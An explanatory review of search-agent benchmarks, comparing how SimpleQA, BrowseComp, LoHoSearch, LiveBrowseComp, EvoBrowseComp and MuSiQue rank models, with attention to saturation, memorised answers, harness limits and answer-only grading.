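SimpleQA scores without search are a worse guide to performance on harder search tasks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* also has short factual questions that models answer from memory, graded with a version of SimpleQA's grader. Across its 15 models, the rank correlation between recall and search scores is only about 0.2. GPT-5 mini recalled 16.0% of the answers and scored 67.9% on the search questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled 63.2% and scored 63.9%. The search questions may be biased against Gemini models, since the makers removed those that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory and used other Gemini models in earlier filters. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest mismatch, the correlation is still weak, at about 0.4.

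### Hard tests that stop being hard

BrowseComp is losing its value for ranking strong models. Zhao and colleagues report that the best score rose from about 30% to over 90% in the roughly ten months up to May 2026. Some of that rise probably comes from better memory and leaked answers.

A fixed question can also get easier while the agents stay the same. Chen and colleagues call this "difficulty collapse," which happens when someone publishes a page that brings the needed facts together, turning a long search into a single lookup. It can happen to MuSiQue questions too.

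Zhao and colleagues built *LoHoSearch* because they think people write questions about things that are too well known. They turned English Wikipedia into a graph $G$ of 7.6 million articles joined by their links, and defined the search space of a link from article $A$ to article $B$ as

$$S(A \rightarrow B) = \{e : \mathrm{type}(e) = \mathrm{type}(A),\ (e \rightarrow B) \in G\}$$

The search space of a clue linking $A$ to $B$ is everything of the same type as $A$ that also links to $B$. If the clue is that a singer performed at a certain festival, the search space is every singer whose article links to that festival. For about half of the 544 questions, Zhao and colleagues picked an obscure answer and three clues, each with a search space of more than three. Only the answer fits all three clues, but several candidates fit any two. MuSiQue questions get harder mainly by adding steps, whereas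 these questions require the agent to check and reject many candidates at each step.

GPT-5.5 scored highest at 34.74%, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 15.99%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 10.02%, though it had scored 58.84% on BrowseComp in the same harness. The best score today is probably higher, because developers have released stronger models since the paper came out in June 2026.

*LoHoSearch* scores are low, but apart from GPT-5.5's they barely separate the leading models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 scored between 12.8% and 16.0%, and the margin of error on 544 questions is about ±3 points. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also lost answers to refusals and service failures. Human checkers could not rule out a second right answer for 29.2% of the questions, so some of the remaining difficulty may be unfair.

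### Rankings on recent questions

Tests built on recent facts reduce how much models can rely on memory, and their papers report that model rankings change. *LiveBrowseComp* compares 11 models in the table below, and every column gives scores with search enabled.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
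| GLM-5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 |

The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two columns, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH. It concludes that scores on fixed benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on recent questions.

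That conclusion depends heavily on DeepSeek-V3.2, which rises from last to sixth. Without it, the correlation is about 0.9. Its BrowseComp score may not be comparable with the others. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes developers' published results for DeepSeek-V3.2 of 51.4% on BrowseComp and 65.0% on BrowseComp-ZH. *LiveBrowseComp* reports the same two figures, so they may have come from DeepSeek's own harness instead of the shared one. The other ten models rank similarly on BrowseComp and on recent questions. The four closed models take the top four places on recent questions, and on BrowseComp only GLM-5.1 comes between them.

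*EvoBrowseComp* has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions whose final answers depend on facts from 2026. AI agents wrote them from live web pages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the English questions, with 46.2% using search and 9.0% without it. People who searched for up to two hours per question solved 22% of a sample of questions from both languages. Wang and colleagues found that three models scored 23 to 28 points lower on the English questions than their published BrowseComp scores, but ranked in the same order.

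Other changes in order may come from the harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash both scored 16.5% in English, below the older DeepSeek-V3.2 at 23.0%. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls per question, and V4-Flash at its maximum reasoning setting exceeded that limit on 75.5% of questions. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% of questions and its score rose to 34.5%. Its lower score may therefore reflect difficulty finishing within 40 calls rather than weaker search ability.

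### Cheap development tests or saturated ones

The results above support using the older sets as convenient development tests for small models. The scores of the eight 7-billion-parameter agents span 70 points on MuSiQue but only 6 on BrowseComp, so a developer is far more likely to notice a real improvement on MuSiQue. MuSiQue also runs offline on a fixed corpus.

This argument gets weaker as small models improve. The same agents' scores already ranged over 44 points on GAIA, whose tasks are closer to the work people want done. Newer papers on fairly small agents often test directly on harder benchmarks. *LexiHorizon* (October 2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter agent and compares it with other models on three harder search benchmarks, including BrowseComp-ZH. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) tests the search ability of a 35-billion-parameter agent on four harder benchmarks,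 including GAIA, BrowseComp and Seal-0, and allows up to 300 turns per task.

SimpleQA with search is clearly saturated and can't rank strong models. The case is less clear for MuSiQue, where strong models are still well short of full marks. In Xiong and Zhang's test, GPT-5.4 scored under 60% on MuSiQue but was well ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it also leads on *LiveBrowseComp*. One pair of models is very thin evidence, and many of the remaining MuSiQue errors may come from ambiguous questions and incomplete reference answers. Running the 11 models in *LiveBrowseComp* on MuSiQue, with the same tools and step limit, would show whether MuSiQue's ranking still carries over to *LiveBrowseComp*.

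### Work that none of these tests grade

All of these tests grade only the final answer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell careful reasoning from a lucky guess, and Wang and colleagues say the same of their own test. An agent that relies on an unreliable page gets full credit if the page happens to be right. SealQA comes closest to testing judgment about sources, but it too grades only the answer. None of the tests checks whether an agent's citations support what it wrote.

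They also leave out long reports, which are the main product of commercial deep research tools. Wan and colleagues note that their test questions are concrete and have few valid answers, whereas users often ask open questions with many possible answers of varying quality.

Short-answer scores may be a poor guide to how well a model writes reports. *The FACTS Leaderboard* tests search separately from writing long responses based on a supplied document, where a judge checks whether the document supports the response. Across its 15 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is close to zero. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on search and fourteenth on faithfulness to the document. The writing task involves no searching, so it covers only part of what a report needs.
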